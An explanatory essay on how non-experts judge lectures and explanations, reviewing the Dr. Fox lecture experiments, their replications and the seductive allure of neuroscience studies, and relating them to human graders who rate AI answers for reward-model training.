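# Technical jargon, the Dr. Fox effect and seductive explanations: how people judge expertise they lack

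## Judging an answer one cannot check

People often have to judge lectures, explanations or expert testimony on subjects they don't know. Psychologists have run experiments since 1973 on what sways them. The Dr. Fox effect is named after the earliest experiment, in which an actor won over an audience of educators with a lecture that had almost no content. The seductive allure effect is that people rate an explanation more highly when it includes irrelevant neuroscience. Other experiments have tested technical terms, needless mathematics, and meaningless sentences that sound profound. The question now matters in practice to AI companies, because they pay people to rate their models' answers and then train the models on the ratings.

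Someone who gave up chemistry at school might be paid to compare two AI answers about how tert-butyl bromide, a simple bromine compound, turns into an alcohol in water. According to one answer, the bromine breaks away first, and a water molecule then attaches to the carbon atom the bromine left and sheds a hydrogen ion. The other describes a concerted bimolecular nucleophilic displacement, with backside attack and inversion of configuration. The plain answer is right. The technical answer describes a real textbook mechanism, but this molecule is too crowded to react that way. Nothing on the screen shows this, and a web search might not help much, because it would confirm that all the terms exist and belong together.

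Graders rate or compare AI answers for use in training or evaluating the AI, and some must judge answers they lack the knowledge to check. How often this happens depends on who employs them. Until December 2024, contractors rating answers by Google's model Gemini were told to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", a rule quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. The new rule told them not to skip such tasks, but to rate the parts they understood and note what knowledge they lacked, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Techzine gives a niche cardiology question as an example of what contractors used to skip. Both reports rest on internal documents that the news site TechCrunch saw.

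Other projects recruit graders by subject. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used 46 contractors, who graded material in fields where they held at least a bachelor's degree, with three contractors grading each comparison. Matching graders to subjects helps, but a chemistry degree covers only some of the questions people ask about chemistry. Experts also often disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

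### How ratings are collected and used

Graders can score answers, choose between two, or do both. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the chip company NVIDIA that did both, with more than 6,400 graders and over 40,000 pairs of answers. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, how technical its language was, length, and overall helpfulness. The grader then compared the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and wrote a sentence or two of reasons. The scale had no zero, so the grader had to prefer one answer. Three to five people judged every pair, and the researchers averaged the three closest verdicts. Graders of science and mathematics questions needed a relevant degree. They could use a search engine but not an AI.

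The NVIDIA guidelines treat technical language as neutral in itself. Text that takes postgraduate training to follow gets the top score for complexity, but that score earns the answer no credit. Graders should mark an answer down for clarity if an average adult would find it very hard and an accessible one was possible. They may follow their own preference about complexity only when two answers tie on everything else. These rules are sensible, but they depend on the grader being able to score correctness separately, and the chemistry grader cannot do that.

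The choices then train a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers as the graders would. In the usual method, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the difference between two scores has to predict the choice. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(grader prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Wang and colleagues used a variant that gives strong preferences more weight.

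After that, the graders are no longer involved. The language model writes several answers to a prompt (four, in the NVIDIA project), the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. So if the reward model learns a preference that graders share, that preference can influence many answers the graders never read. Reward models do have measurable biases, for instance towards longer answers. Companies also use graders to evaluate finished models, by counting how often people choose one model's answers over another's.

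Not all training depends on such judgments. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or whether a program passes a test. Human ratings matter most where no such check exists, and companies still buy many of them. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several lost the work for getting an AI to do it. Leaked documents in Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) show people reading real users' prompts for the same purpose.

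### Why people lean on cues

A person who cannot check an answer can still judge it by cues, which are visible features of the answer or its source from which the person infers its quality. A confident tone, a professor's title or jargon may serve as a cue. Jargon is the specialised vocabulary of an expert group, mostly unfamiliar to outsiders.

It is reasonable to judge answers one cannot check, because nobody can learn everything. People specialise and take most of what they know from others, which Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) discuss as the "division of cognitive labour" in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. This works only if outsiders have some way of telling whom to trust. Chemists talk about nucleophiles and most people who know no chemistry do not, so the word is some evidence that a speaker knows chemistry, even to a listener who has no idea what it means.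 Cruz and Lombrozo tested how far laypeople use jargon in this way.

How strongly jargon suggests that an answer is correct depends on how often it also appears in wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of correct answers to chemistry questions contain specialist terms, but only 20% of wrong ones do. A judge who starts at even odds and sees such terms should raise the chance that the answer is correct to 75%, because the terms are three times as common in correct answers. If the same terms become easy for anyone to use, and 60% of wrong answers contain them too, the judge should stay at 50%, because the terms no longer help separate correct answers from wrong ones.

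A cue helps only while it goes with competence and is hard to fake. Jargon from human writers used to meet both conditions fairly well, since learning to use it fluently took much of the same study that produced the competence. But a language model can use the whole vocabulary of the textbooks as easily to describe a wrong mechanism as a right one. Jargon in AI answers may still be some evidence of competence, since better models may well use terms more exactly, but a grader can't assume that the old connection still holds.

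### What a rating measures

When people are asked how good a lecture or text was, their answers can mean at least four different things. They may be reporting enjoyment (how pleasant it was), satisfaction (how good the explanation felt), comprehensibility (how easy they found it to understand), or belief that it is correct. An explanation can feel satisfying even if it is false or the reader didn't understand it.

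People can easily enjoy an answer without believing it, or believe it without understanding it. A comic lecture can be great fun and convince nobody. The chemistry grader may find the technical answer nearly impossible to follow and, partly for that reason, take it to be right. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore asked readers to rate separately, on seven-point scales, how satisfying the explanation was, how comprehensible, and, in some of their studies, how true. They also asked how much readers thought they had learned and how expert the source seemed, but not how much they enjoyed the explanation. For comprehensibility, they asked whether readers felt able to understand and connect the statements, but did not test whether they could.

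Experiments on how people judge expertise measure different things. Audiences of the Dr. Fox lectures filled in questionnaires about the lecturer, which perhaps came closest to measuring enjoyment and satisfaction, and in some replications they also took a test on the content. In studies of irrelevant neuroscience, participants usually rate how satisfying an explanation is, while mock jurors give a verdict, which has more to do with belief. Evidence that jargon raises one kind of rating is therefore not evidence that it raises another.

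A grader's choice between two AI answers reduces all of this to one number. Wang and colleagues looked for key words in the reasons their graders wrote. On science and mathematics questions, 62.4% of the reasons contained a word about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and 56.5% contained one about clarity, relevance or format. Only 10.7% had a word about how simple or difficult the answer was. Key words are a crude measure, and people don't always know what influenced them. Still, these graders mentioned clarity, relevance or format almost as often as correctness, even though they had relevant degrees and their instructions ranked correctness above clarity.

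### Leniency and discrimination

If an experiment finds that jargon raises ratings, the jargon may have made people more lenient, so that they rate both good and bad items higher. Or it may have made them worse at discrimination, which is the ability to rate good items above bad ones.

An invented example shows the difference. A judge reads answers one at a time, half of them good and half bad, and accepts or rejects each. The first row of the table gives the results for answers without jargon, and the other rows give two possible results for answers with it.

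| Situation | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jargon | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 1.37 |
| Jargon makes the judge more lenient | 90% | 46% | 44 points | 1.38 |
| Jargon weakens discrimination | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 0.84 |

The last column holds the standard measure of discrimination: d′ (read "d prime") is how far apart good and bad answers lie, on average, in the judge's impression of them, counted in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values scatter around their average. The entry on signal detection theory in the OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the formula as

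d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is here the share of good answers that the judge accepts, the false-alarm rate is the share of bad ones, and z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For the first row, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, which gives 1.37.

In the second row, the difference between the acceptance rates shrinks from 50 points to 44, but d′ barely changes. Subtracting one rate from the other would therefore wrongly suggest that the judge had got worse. The encyclopedia's example of a memory test for faces shows the same problem. One participant recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly recognises 16% of the new ones, while another scores 98% and 50%. The second gets fewer answers right overall, 74% against 84%, because they say yes more readily, but both have a d′ of 2.0. The calculation assumes that impressions of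 good and bad items follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real judgments.

An experiment also needs both good and bad explanations. If it includes only bad ones and finds that jargon raises their ratings, it can't show whether jargon made readers worse at telling good from bad, because nobody knows how the same jargon would have affected the ratings of good ones. The encyclopedia calls testing only one kind a surprisingly common mistake.

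Leniency still does harm, since the judge in the second row accepts 16 more bad answers in every hundred. Having the judge pick the better of two answers solves this if the judge is generous to everything, because the choice needs no threshold for acceptance. It doesn't solve it if jargon itself makes an answer look better and only one of the two has it. In the example, jargon raises an answer's apparent quality by about 0.43 standard deviations. On the same bell-curve assumptions, the judge would pick a good answer over a bad one about 83% of the time if both were plain, but about 75% of the time if only the bad one had jargon. Between two equally good answers, the one with jargon would win about 62% of the time.

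### Study designs and effect sizes

Cruz and Lombrozo's first study used a within-subjects design, in which each participant sees all versions of the material. The 737 participants each read three explanations that differed in their use of jargon. A later study used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one version and the researchers compare groups. Its 1,012 participants read social media posts, and each saw either the jargon version or the plain one.

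Within-subjects studies need fewer participants because each person rates every version, so a tendency to rate everything high doesn't affect the comparison. However, participants can see how the versions differ and may guess what the experiment is about. To reduce this risk in the later study, Cruz and Lombrozo removed a question that asked how "jargony" the text was. A grader choosing between two answers to the same question also sees how they differ, so within-subjects results are probably the better guide to pairwise grading.

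Experiments use different scales, so researchers often report a standardised effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If a plain explanation averages 4.0 on a seven-point scale, a technical version averages 4.5, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25, the effect size is 0.4. A randomly chosen rating of the technical version would then be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the plain one about 61% of the time. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some within-subjects studies divide instead by the standard deviation of the change in each person's rating from one version to the other, which is smaller when the two ratings are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.7, the same half-point difference gives an effect size of 0.52.

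## The Dr. Fox lecture and its repetitions

In 1970 the psychiatry department of the University of Southern California's medical school held a continuing education conference at Lake Tahoe. The organisers billed the first speaker, Dr. Myron L. Fox, as an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He spoke on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and few psychiatrists would have known how it might apply to training doctors.

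"Dr. Fox" was Michael Fox, an actor who had often played doctors on television and knew nothing about game theory, according to Improbable Research's *The Legendary Dr Fox Lecture* (2011). Three researchers, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, had trained him only the day before the lecture. They gave him a *Scientific American* article on game theory, which he turned into a talk full of vague phrases, invented words and contradictions. An article in the magazine *Significance* adds that he used phrases from the *Scientific American* piece without their meaning and mixed them with relevant-sounding references to unrelated subjects. His invented credentials included a post at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine and study under John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory.

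Fox had an hour for the talk and half an hour for discussion (Armstrong, 1980). The researchers then showed a film of the lecture to two more groups, according to *Forførende entusiasme*, a Norwegian review of the Dr. Fox research (Strømsø, 2016). The forum post *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* lists the three audiences as 11 people at the conference, 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators taking a graduate course in the philosophy of education. None of the 55 realised that the talk was nonsense.

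Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published the result in 1973 as *The Doctor Fox Lecture: A Paradigm of Educational Seduction*. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1977), they hypothesized that a sufficiently impressive lecture can leave experienced students satisfied that they have learned, even if its content is irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless. This implies both that the audience will be satisfied and that they will think they have learned something, but the researchers collected evidence only of satisfaction.

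### What the questionnaire asked

After the talk, listeners filled in a short questionnaire of mostly yes-or-no questions. The table gives six of the questions, with the majority answers David Walker lists in an *Editorial* for the teaching journal *ergo*. The last column is about whether a listener could honestly have given that answer after an hour of entertaining nonsense.

| Question | Majority answer | Could it be true of this talk? |
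|---|---|---|
| Did he dwell upon the obvious? | No | Yes. Little of it was clear enough to be obvious. |
| Did he seem interested in his subject? | Yes | Yes. The actor was playing an enthusiast. |
| Did he put his material across in an interesting way? | Yes | Yes. He was funny and lively. |
| Did he stimulate your thinking? | Yes | Yes. A baffling talk can make people think. |
| Did he use enough examples to clarify his material? | Yes | Hardly. He gave examples, but there was nothing for them to clarify. |
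| Did he present his material in a well-organized form? | Yes | Only on the surface, since the statements contradicted each other. |

So a listener could have given four of the six favourable answers without being fooled. According to Significance, everyone in the live audience said that Fox had stimulated their thinking, while 90% found the material well organised and the same share found it interestingly presented. In a group of 11, though, one person's answer changes the result by nine percentage points. Walker puts the share who said that Fox had stimulated their thinking at over 90%, but points out that this does not show how good the thinking was.

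The answers about examples and organisation are harder to excuse. They suggest that many listeners mistook the form of an argument for an actual argument, or gave the speaker the benefit of the doubt. At least one person also answered on the questionnaire that they had read Dr. Fox's publications, although he had none. That listener may have confused him with somebody else, or may just have been answering yes to every question.

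The written comments were more mixed than the yes-or-no answers. Listeners wrote that they had enjoyed the talk and that Fox had a warm manner. But one found the presentation "too intellectual", and another thought that Fox had left out some last phrases which "would have tied together his ideas for me". A commenter on *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* reads these criticisms as face-saving ways of admitting that they hadn't understood a word. If so, some of the audience noticed that the talk made no sense to them, but blamed the speaker's style or their own limits instead of concluding that it was nonsense.

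Nobody tested the listeners or asked whether they had understood the lecture or learned anything from it. Ware later conceded this in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974), where he and Reed Williams wrote that it was therefore impossible to know whether an illusion of learning had occurred. An older anecdote they retell suggests that listeners can praise a lecture without such an illusion. A speaker introduced as an expert gave a class a confident talk made of vague generalities, on a topic he didn't know. The students applauded and almost unanimously rated him well, but admitted afterwards that they couldn't recall anything informative he had said.

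The study also had no control group. All three audiences heard the same nonsense from the same charming man with the same credentials, so the ratings can't be attributed to any one of these, and an audience at such a conference might have rated any speaker as highly. A commenter in the forum thread *Doctor Fox's Lecture* (2011) suggested that someone should also give an accurate and interesting talk badly, to see whether these audiences ever give poor ratings.

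It is still remarkable that 55 educated people sat through the lecture, the first group with a chance to question the speaker, and none of them recognized it as a hoax. This result doesn't depend on the wording of a questionnaire, but it does depend on people voicing their doubts, and they have good reasons to keep quiet when the speaker is a guest from another field.

### Six versions of one lecture

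In the autumn of 1973, Ware and Williams ran an experiment at Southern Illinois University that compared versions of a lecture and tested the people who watched them. They filmed the same actor lecturing on the biochemistry of memory from scripts that covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points. They replaced the missing points with descriptions of experiments without the results, unrelated stories, announcements of what the lecture would cover, and circular remarks. The actor delivered each script twice, once flatly and once expressively, with the enthusiasm, humour and warmth that Ware and Williams called "seduction". Nobody introduced him this time, so he had no credentials to impress the audience.

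The researchers randomly divided the 207 students, who came from three general studies classes, into six groups. Each group watched one film of about 20 minutes. The students then rated the lecture on 18 items, which the researchers combined into a single satisfaction score, and took a 26-question multiple-choice test on the topic. The table shows the group averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

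| Delivery | Teaching points | Satisfaction | Test score (out of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 (13.9) | 12.5 (5.3) |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 (15.2) | 10.9 (3.4) |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 (13.7) | 9.5 (2.7) |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 (15.2) | 9.5 (3.9) |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 (11.5) | 7.7 (2.6) |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 (11.5) | 8.4 (2.2) |

At every level of content, students who saw the expressive version were more satisfied. The gap was 9.3 points (about 0.6 standard deviations) for the fullest lecture, 23.6 points (about 1.8) for the middle one and 19.5 points (about 1.5) for the emptiest. Only the last two gaps were statistically significant on the strict test that Ware and Williams used.

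Content also affected satisfaction, but more so when the delivery was flat. When Fox spoke flatly, cutting the lecture from 26 points of content to 4 lowered his satisfaction rating by 14.3 points, or about 1.06 standard deviations. When he spoke expressively, the same cut lowered it by 4.1 points, or 0.30 standard deviations. This interaction, in which the effect of one variable depends on the level of another, was statistically significant. Assuming that ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of the fullest lecture would be higher than one of the emptiest about 77% of the time under flat delivery, but only about 58% of the time under expressive delivery.

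Expressive delivery made the students more lenient and also worse at telling apart lectures with more and less content. The standard deviations don't suggest that the fullest expressive lecture failed to get higher ratings because the scale had run out of room, since ratings of the expressive lectures were spread about as widely as any in the table. The students who saw flat lectures were not especially discerning either. They rated the lecture with 14 points almost the same as the one with 4, and only the fullest stood out.

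A student who has watched one short lecture on an unfamiliar subject also has little idea how much it should have covered. Four points in 20 minutes may seem reasonable to someone who doesn't know that another version has 26. Students might have noticed the difference more easily if they had seen two versions, even with a charming lecturer. The experiment didn't test this, since each student saw only one.

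### Expressive delivery and learning

Students who saw the expressive versions also did better on the test. They got 3.0 more questions right after the lecture with the most content, 3.2 more after the middle one and 1.1 more after the one with the least. The average gain across the three was about 0.69 standard deviations. Delivery and content both affected the scores, and delivery explained more of the variation. Ware and Williams found no significant interaction between the two.

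The scores were low, and some of the correct answers must have been guesses. If every question had four options and students knew nothing about the subject beforehand, pure guessing would earn 6.5 out of 26. On those assumptions, the average of 12.5 for the fullest expressive lecture would mean that the typical student learned about eight of the 26 points, and the 9.5 for the flat version would mean about four. Students who saw the expressive lecture with only four points would have learned all four, which would explain how they matched the students who heard 26 points delivered flatly.

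The most extreme comparison in the experiment was between the expressive lecture with 4 points and the flat lecture with 26. Their satisfaction scores, 53.9 and 48.7, did not differ significantly, and the two groups had the same average on the test. If a lecture is meant to increase what students know, it was fair to rate these two about equally. The ratings were misleading among the expressive lectures, where test scores fell from 12.5 to 9.5 as the content was reduced but satisfaction barely changed.

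Livelier delivery raised test scores, perhaps because students paid more attention and therefore learned more, or perhaps because they were in a better mood and tried harder on the test. Ware and Williams raised both possibilities but could not separate them. In an earlier experiment by Coats and Smidchens, lecturers delivered one script word for word with more or less gesture and vocal variety, and listeners to the more dynamic versions learned more.

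Recent, much larger experiments support an effect on learning. *Teacher's nonverbal expressiveness boosts students' attitudes and achievements* (Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer, 2025) reports three controlled experiments on online teaching, with 1,465 participants in six samples. Expressive teachers got better ratings, and their students scored higher on tests of what they had learned. Without an expressive teacher, achievement varied widely between samples, but offering students an incentive to do well, or describing the teacher as highly prestigious, raised scores to the level that expressive teaching produced. This fits the idea that a lively lecturer motivates students, and that students who are already motivated need this less.

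Expressiveness therefore helps make a lecture effective, at least for an audience with no other reason to pay attention, though it can also distract people from the lecture's quality. A student who rates a lively lecturer highly may be reporting this benefit correctly while missing how little the lecture covers.

### Listeners with a reason to learn

In 1976 Williams and Ware published an experiment that paid students according to how many test questions they got right, to imitate the incentive to listen that most students have, such as an exam. According to Strømsø, half of the students heard about the money before the lecture, and the other half only after they had watched and rated it. This time the lecturer's expressiveness made no difference to the test results. Students still rated the expressive lecturer well, regardless of how much he covered.

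That last result came from a total score, which combines ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, knowledge and organisation. Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed the data from two of the experiments. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and found five groups. The students had seen the lectures under three incentive conditions, which made a considerable difference.

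In the condition most like a real course, students knew before the lecture that they had something to gain from learning. Expressiveness raised only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm. Content raised their exam results and their ratings of his knowledge, but not their ratings of his enthusiasm. Marsh and Roche (1997), summarising the reanalysis, report that content also raised the ratings of organisation and clarity. These students therefore judged the lecturer fairly accurately. The expressive lecturer's total rating was high partly because some questions in effect asked whether he was expressive, and answering those correctly is not really a bias.

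Students without an incentive behaved much as the original Dr. Fox story would suggest. Expressiveness affected their exam results and all five kinds of rating, including ratings of the lecturer's knowledge, more than content did. So the same films could produce the Dr. Fox effect or not, depending on whether the students had a reason to follow the argument.

I would not put all the weight on this reanalysis, though.

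Meier and Feldhusen reused the films in 1979 with a questionnaire that separated the different kinds of rating, and Strømsø's account of their results supports the opposite conclusion. The lecturer's expressiveness went with higher ratings on every dimension, even those unrelated to enthusiasm, while content affected only the ratings of how well he explained things. Meier and Feldhusen told some students that the ratings would count towards the lecturer's promotion and others that they would help him improve. This made no difference, unlike the reward for learning in the other experiments.

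Also in 1979, Perry, Abrami and Leventhal came closer to ordinary teaching by replacing the actor with a real professor, who lectured on the students' own field. The students rated a film of the lecture, took a test, and came back a week later to do both again. In between they could read texts on the topic, and half of them could earn extra course credit on the second test. Strømsø calls the results hard to interpret. The researchers concluded that the Dr. Fox effect occurred in only one of four groups, the students who were offered credit but had not studied the texts. This is unexpected given Marsh and Ware's result, since these students had an incentive. Perhaps an incentive helps only if it gets people to engage with the material, but one group in one experiment is weak evidence for that.

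In 1982 Abrami, Leventhal and Perry reviewed the whole series in *Educational Seduction* and combined the results of 12 versions of the experiment. The table compares their conclusions, as Marsh and Roche report them, with effect sizes calculated from the averages in Ware and Williams's first experiment. The content row compares lectures that covered 26 points with lectures that covered 4.

| What changed | Satisfaction, first experiment | Ratings, 1982 review | Test score, first experiment | Achievement, 1982 review |
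|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive rather than flat delivery | 1.29 | Substantial | 0.69 | Small |
| More rather than less content | 0.68 | Small | 0.58 | Substantial |

The review and the first experiment both found that delivery influences ratings more than content does. Their findings on learning differed. When Abrami and colleagues combined the studies, content affected learning much more than delivery did. This makes the ratings look worse than they did in the first experiment, because they reflected content least even though it mattered most for learning.

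These numbers cannot show that delivery generally matters more than content, because an effect size depends on how much the two versions differ, and the experimenters chose that difference. The effect of delivery would have been smaller if they had compared a lively lecturer with a fairly lively one. Abrami and colleagues similarly warned that most real lecturers fall somewhere between the extremes in the films.

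### The original film, forty years later

The later experiments measured what students learned, but not whether they believed they had learned. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, asked university students who had watched the original film whether they believed they had learned from it. They also used the original questionnaire and tested several innocent explanations for the high ratings.

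Fox may have been rated favourably because people tend to agree with questionnaire statements. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* that Peer and Babad therefore reversed the wording of the questions and explicitly warned some students about this tendency. They also replaced the yes-or-no answers with six-point scales. They left out the introduction that presented Fox as a world expert, in case his invented credentials had impressed people. They also showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory, in case he fooled only people who didn't know the subject. Students in every version still rated him favourably.

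According to Strømsø, the graduate students who knew game theory made clear in conversation that they considered the content meaningless, though they found Fox engaging and entertaining. Since these students rated the lecture without being fooled by it, a favourable rating on this questionnaire does not prove that anyone was fooled, in 2014 or in 1973.

Peer and Babad then asked the students directly whether they had learned anything. Kurtz writes that almost all of them said they had not, however the question was worded. Peer and Babad concluded that the students had enjoyed the lecture without believing they had learned from it, and that this ruled out "educational seduction".

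Strømsø looked more closely at their results and found that about 30% of participants across the seven groups did report learning something, so "almost all" is an exaggeration and "ruled out" is too strong. FORRT, which keeps a database of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 1973 study and records its outcome as mixed in *The Doctor Fox Lecture*. That seems fairer, because the favourable ratings held up but only a minority believed they had learned something.

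The 30% is also hard to interpret. Some of these students may have been right in a modest way, since Fox took his phrases from a real article and someone who had never heard of game theory could at least have learned that it exists. Others may have overestimated what they knew, as students often do after ordinary lectures. Strømsø thinks this general tendency is a more likely cause than the lecturer's charm, though charm might make it worse. Everyone watched the same lively performance, so we can't tell from the film alone whether a duller one would have persuaded fewer people.

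Another problem with asking people whether they learned anything is that the question prompts them to look back for something they could name, and after this lecture they would find very little. The listeners in 1970 were not asked this, so they might have gone home with a vague sense of having learned about game theory, which one direct question would have dispelled. Peer and Babad showed that most students answer sensibly when asked, but not what they would have assumed if nobody had asked.

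Their result still undermines the usual account. Naftulin and colleagues inferred from the audience's enjoyment of the lecture that they thought they had learned from it, but most of Peer and Babad's students enjoyed it without thinking they had learned. Few of those who repeated the story seem to have checked it against the film. Mikhail Simkin, who studies how scientists cite papers they haven't read, wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 article. Kurtz reports that five of the 48 who replied had seen the footage. Babad admitted that he too had cited the article without seeing the film, and said that watching it changed his mind and led to the replication.

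### Credentials, delivery and double talk

The lecture at Lake Tahoe combined impressive credentials, expert delivery and a text full of double talk, and Naftulin and colleagues varied none of them. Peer and Babad's students rated Fox well without the introduction, so he didn't need the credentials, at least with young people watching a film. But no version of the original lecture removed only the charm or only the invented terms.

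Ware and Williams, like most of the later experimenters, varied delivery and content separately but did not test jargon as a variable of its own. A script with 26 points about the biochemistry of memory probably contained more technical terms than one with 4, so the vocabulary would have changed along with the content. When students preferred the fullest of the lectures delivered flatly, they may have been responding to its information, its scientific sound, or the absence of rambling stories. To measure the effect of jargon, an experimenter would have to make the same points in the same manner and change only the words.

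## Irrelevant neuroscience in psychological explanations

Deena Weisberg and four colleagues published a similar experiment in 2008, using written explanations instead of lectures. They took short explanations of psychological findings and added references to the brain that contributed nothing to the reasoning. Their paper, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave the seductive allure effect its name.

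The materials covered 18 findings. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, reprint the one about the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. If half of all people know that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut, someone who knows it might guess 80%. In the good explanation, the cause was that people have trouble leaving their own point of view and project their knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was circular and only restated the finding: "subjects make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others". Each explanation also had a version with neuroscience, which attributed the curse to "frontal lobe brain circuitry, known to be involved in self-knowledge".

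All thinking happens somewhere in the brain, so naming the place doesn't explain why people misjudge what others know. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the added jargon mostly translated information from the description of the finding into neuroscience terms.

Participants rated how satisfying they found each explanation, from −3 to +3. They included 81 novices, 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience class, and 48 neuroscience experts. Novices and experts each saw both good and bad explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without it. The students saw all four kinds because there were too few of them to divide into groups.

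Novices, students and experts all preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Väth and colleagues give the original averages as 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience helped the bad explanations most. It raised novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations, but made no significant difference to novices' ratings of good ones. Experts did not rate circular explanations any higher when they included neuroscience, and they rated good explanations lower.

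The neuroscience made novices worse at telling good explanations from bad ones, because it raised their ratings of only the bad ones. A ceiling effect probably doesn't explain this, since an average of 0.88 is well below the scale's maximum of 3. But later experiments mostly haven't found this pattern, and several suggest that neuroscience leads readers to rate both good and bad explanations more highly.

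### Longer explanations

In the original materials, the explanations with neuroscience were always longer than those without. *Discover*'s "Critiquing a Classic" objected to this difference and added that the extra text also made the explanations more complex. It proposed a control that replaced the neuroscience with more psychology. The objection is serious because people tend to prefer longer explanations even when the extra words add nothing.

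Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, used four of the original findings to test whether explanations with neuroscience appeal to readers because they are longer. They padded the plain explanations with empty remarks about psychology until they were as long as the neuroscience versions. They also cut the neuroscience versions to the length of the plain ones, in case readers disliked the padding. The abstract reports 322 participants, but the method section lists 204 university students and 177 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a total of 381. Each person saw explanations of one length, either all with neuroscience or all without.

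| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good or circular explanation | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long or short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 |

Irrelevant neuroscience still raised ratings when explanations were equally long, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. But the gain was only about 0.13 standard deviations, and length mattered just as much. The two effects were independent, so together they would have raised ratings by about 0.45 points in the original materials, roughly half of it from the extra words.

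This estimate agrees fairly well with direct replications of the original experiment. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran the 2008 experiment five more times, with 797 people in all. They combined their results with the original results and found that neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). The effect is easy to reproduce, though the amount due to neuroscience itself may be nearer 0.2 points.

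The 2015 experiment did not reproduce the special benefit for circular explanations. The statistical model that best fitted the ratings had no interaction between neuroscience and explanation quality, so neuroscience raised the ratings of good and bad explanations by about the same amount.

### What readers may have inferred

Another objection is that readers may have had some reason to find the neuroscience informative. Leong and McKenzie (2020), in *Intentional Use of Logically Irrelevant Neuroscience Information*, propose that people assume such details are relevant because they were included, since otherwise "why include it?" People ordinarily understand each other this way. A mechanic who mentions the fuel pump while explaining why a car won't start presumably thinks the fuel pump has something to do with it.

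The added neuroscience sentence about the curse of knowledge may have helped some readers. It mentions self-knowledge, which suggests that people consult what they know themselves when they judge what others know. The good explanation gives a similar cause, but the circular one leaves it out. A charitable reader could have inferred the missing cause from the added sentence and been right to find the circular explanation more satisfying with it. Nobody seems to have checked whether readers did this, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that all of the added neuroscience was equally irrelevant.

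Differences between the findings also suggest that readers were looking for a cause. Weisberg and colleagues found little benefit from adding neuroscience to explanations of the attentional blink, the tendency to miss something that appears just after something else has caught one's attention. Those explanations put the neuroscience in a separate sentence, and some readers remarked that it had no connection with the blink. The benefit was larger where the wording presented the brain as part of the cause, as in an explanation of babies' arithmetic in which the parietal lobe "governed" what the babies expected.

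### Choosing between a good and a bad explanation

In their second study, Weisberg and colleagues showed each participant a good and a circular explanation of the same finding and asked which was more satisfying. Participants could also answer that the two were equal, so someone answering at random would have picked the good explanation a third of the time. The study had 260 participants according to the method section and 255 according to the abstract.

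| Where the neuroscience appeared | Good explanation chosen |
|---|---|
| In both explanations | 72.0% |
| In neither explanation | 63.5% |
| Only in the circular explanation | 51.7% |

People did at least as well when both explanations contained neuroscience as when neither did. So the neuroscience made whichever explanation contained it more appealing, without hiding the difference in quality. It misled people when only the worse explanation contained it, and in that case choosing between two answers doesn't protect against leniency. The experiment had no fourth condition, with neuroscience only in the good explanation, which would have shown whether it adds as much appeal there.

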